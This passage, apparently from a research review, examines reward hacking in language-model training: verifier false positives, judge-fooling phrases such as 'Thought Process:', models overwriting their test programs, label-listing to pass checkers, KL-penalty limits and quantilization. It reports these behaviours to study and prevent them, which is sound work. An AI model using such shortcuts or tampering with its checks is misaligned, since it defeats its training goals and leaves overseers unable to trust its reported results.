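The same argument rules out a correction guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without reducing correct answers. If we swap the labels of the two groups, the record stays the same, but a correction that removed errors now removes correct answers. A penalty for drifting from a reference model has the same problem, because it uses only the model and the verifier.

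These results assume that designers know nothing else about the task. But someone who reads the answers and sees that most are empty knows the empty ones are wrong, even if the verifier marked them correct.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. They use the audited errors to calculate a change in the model that would make such errors less likely, then remove the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance is still rising by 1 point per step and accepted errors are falling by 2 points, correct answers must be rising by 3 points.

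If the audits cover all accepted errors, and the correction keeps enough effect on them throughout training, the share h at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) × h(0) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective it is, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors from ordinary training. The first part fades with time. The second remains as long as the pressure does, but a stronger correction makes it smaller.

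The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn a reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40 percent answers that it would reject.

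| Training for 20 rounds | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, and about 98 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. The researchers had taught the model the shortcut and put it in every prompt, so the experiment shows how training strengthens an existing shortcut but doesn't measure how often a model finds one by itself.

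The result with full audits is also less impressive than it looks. If designers know which accepted answers are correct, and every rejected answer is wrong, they know all the true rewards and could train on those. The result with a quarter of the audits is more useful, because it lost only 2 points.

Other work suggests that occasional accurate checks can prevent a plateau more easily than a collapse. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn most of a plateau into a delay. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two. In most cases, the models kept using the triggers but learned to give correct answers alongside them.

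An audit before training would probably miss a rare trigger, but repeated audits of the model's answers during training would find one that is spreading. If half the answers contain it, a sample of ten has a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### Errors in working graders

The researchers designed the errors in all these experiments, but models also find errors that graders already have. Gupta and Joshi report that in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a judge that tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning. In the end, 94.26 percent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

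Whether a model finds such an error can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe another study, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), in which five of ten training runs on the same mathematics problems collapsed. In most of these, the model settled into giving empty answers within about 170 steps. Training the judge further on known triggers reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a new search found triggers that the improved judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

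False positives in real graders aren't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that gaps in the tests for short Python programs raised the average training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The extra false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. One plausible reason is that each gap was specific to one problem, so a program that wrongly passed one test suite didn't teach the model a trick that worked on the others.

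### A correct score for the wrong thing

A grader can also work exactly as specified and still reward bad behaviour, as in the boat race. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Amodei and Clark (2016) rewarded the agent with the game's score. According to Everitt and colleagues, circling the lagoon lost every race but scored about 20 percent more than a winning strategy.

Suppose a winning boat scores 1,000 points and the circling boat scores 1,200. If the circling boat had earned only 100 points and the counter had recorded 1,200 by mistake, points would have been the right quantity to reward, and a better counter would fix the error. In the actual game, the boat really had earned its points. The counter was correct, but points were the wrong quantity to reward, which is called reward misspecification.

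We can tell the two apart by asking whether a perfect measurement of the quantity named in the reward rule would have changed the reward. It would have with a dirty camera lens, but not with the boat. Three independent counters would all show 1,200 points for the boat, so the method that estimates noise rates from three readings would find no errors.

### One problem or two?

Everitt and colleagues count both a short circuit and a badly chosen rule as causes of reward corruption. This is reasonable for predicting behaviour, because the agent receives only the observed reward. It would circle the lagoon just as readily, and with the same regret, if a broken counter had awarded the extra points.

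We also treat exploitable errors and misspecified rewards together because the boundary between them depends on how we describe the grader's job. The verifier in Moya and colleagues' digit task makes many false positives if its job is to check the whole sequence, but if its job is to check the last two digits, it never makes a mistake and the reward is misspecified.

The argument for distinguishing exploitable errors from misspecified rewards is that they need different fixes. Repeated measurements reduce random errors, and a more accurate grader makes fewer errors of any kind, but neither corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing.

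*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, gives some evidence for this. According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers trained models on medical questions, using a judge that graded answers against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The rubric therefore rewarded the wrong things even when the judge applied it mostly correctly.

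The distinction is still worth keeping for designers, even though the agent can't observe it. It also affects how they should audit the reward. An auditor who checks only whether the judge applied the rubric correctly will find the judge's mistakes but miss flaws in the rubric. To find those, the auditor has to check whether the answer is what the designers wanted.

### Results on misspecified rewards

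Theoretical work shows that almost any mismatch between the specified reward and the true reward can cause problems. Moya and colleagues, following Skalse and colleagues (2022), call a reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The boat-racing reward is hackable in this sense because it ranks circling above winning.

Even a reward that ranks every single behaviour correctly can be hackable. Suppose three behaviours have these rewards:

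| Behaviour | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards rank C first and A last. But a policy that chooses C 55 percent of the time and A the rest averages 0.55 on both, which is better than always choosing B by observed reward and worse by true reward.

The definition concerns which policies exist and doesn't cover whether training will find the bad one. Moya and colleagues' condition on a and h partly addresses this, because it specifies when training moves from a better policy to a worse one with a higher observed reward.

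Moya and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) as experimental evidence that the loss of true reward grows as optimization gets stronger. For example, suppose longer answers are more useful up to 500 words and less useful after that, but a reward model gives one point for every 100 words. Training first improves the answers by lengthening them, then makes them too long. Moya and colleagues also cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) as evidence that more capable models can widen the gap between observed and true reward.

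Designers often try to limit such damage by penalizing drift from a reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that the usual penalty, based on KL divergence, doesn't solve the problem if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer's reward is too high by more than M is 1/M². The model can leave 99 percent of its behaviour unchanged and, for the other 1 percent, choose only answers whose errors exceed 10,000. This raises the average observed reward by at least about 100, while its KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.01 × ln(10,000²), or 0.18. If the model instead chooses answers with errors above a million in 0.1 percent of cases, it gains at least about 1,000 and the divergence is at most 0.03, so it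 can gain more reward while drifting less.

If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, they could raise the average reward by at most 0.6 at a divergence of 0.18 from the reference model. If the errors have heavy tails, the penalty still keeps the model close to the reference model, so a bounded true reward can't fall far. But the model can earn a very large observed reward without improving at its task.

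Recent studies have found misspecified rewards in tasks once thought safe because a program checks the result. Gupta and Joshi describe *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the model's answer gave each example the right label. Trained models often listed the labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. Observed and true reward began to diverge at about step 250. They did not diverge when the models were trained with a checker designed to close this loophole.

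Models can also learn a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), the model could overwrite the program that tested its work. According to Gupta and Joshi, six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models without this preparation also learned to hack, but their true reward levelled off instead of collapsing. As with Egashira and colleagues' keywords, it mattered whether the model already produced the behaviour.

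The harm may also extend beyond the task with the faulty reward. Moya and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) and an earlier study of reward tampering as evidence that a model that learns to hack can go on to misbehave more broadly. If so, designers can't measure the harm from an exploitable error just by counting the wrong answers it produces on that task.

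### Quantilization

Optimizing a bad reward less aggressively can limit the damage. A quantilizing agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor (2016), visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ. It stays there instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward.

This works if states with high rewards are much more common than corrupt ones. Suppose there are S states, at most q of them are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of all states have rewards of δ or more. The list then has at least (1 − δ)S states, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)S). Otherwise, the agent earns at least δ per step. Its regret per step is therefore at most

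1 − δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)S)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/S), which limits regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/S))². For a building with a hundred rooms, two of them corrupt, the threshold is 0.86 and the regret is at most 0.26 per step. An agent that goes to the room with the highest observed reward can have a regret of up to 0.99 per step.

The random choice helps because high observed rewards attract the agent to corrupt states. Ordinary exploration doesn't have the same effect, because an agent that sometimes acts at random will still mostly end up in the corrupt state if most actions lead there.

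Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward, and the last column shows what an agent would earn if it picked evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

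| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did much better with two or four goals. These results are averages, and individual runs varied widely because an agent that happens to choose the corrupt tile stays there.

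With one goal, the list contained the same two tiles at all three thresholds, so each agent should have earned about 0.45. The agent with δ = 0.8 earned only 0.05, which is too low to be chance over 100 runs. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the experiment supports the theory only when there are several goals.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that quantilization could work well in the boat race. An agent willing to give up about 20 percent of its score could choose from many ways of winning, and circling the lagoon would be only one of them. But a boat can't earn points by staying in one place, so the agent would need a more general method that chooses between policies that earn their rewards in different states. Everitt and colleagues describe such a method and say that it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

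Quantilization also fails if most of the behaviour that earns a high reward is bad. Suppose each answer in the digit task has six digits. The verifier accepts any answer whose last two digits are right, so it accepts 10,000 different answers, and only one of them is correct. An agent that chose among them uniformly at random would be wrong 99.99 percent of the time.
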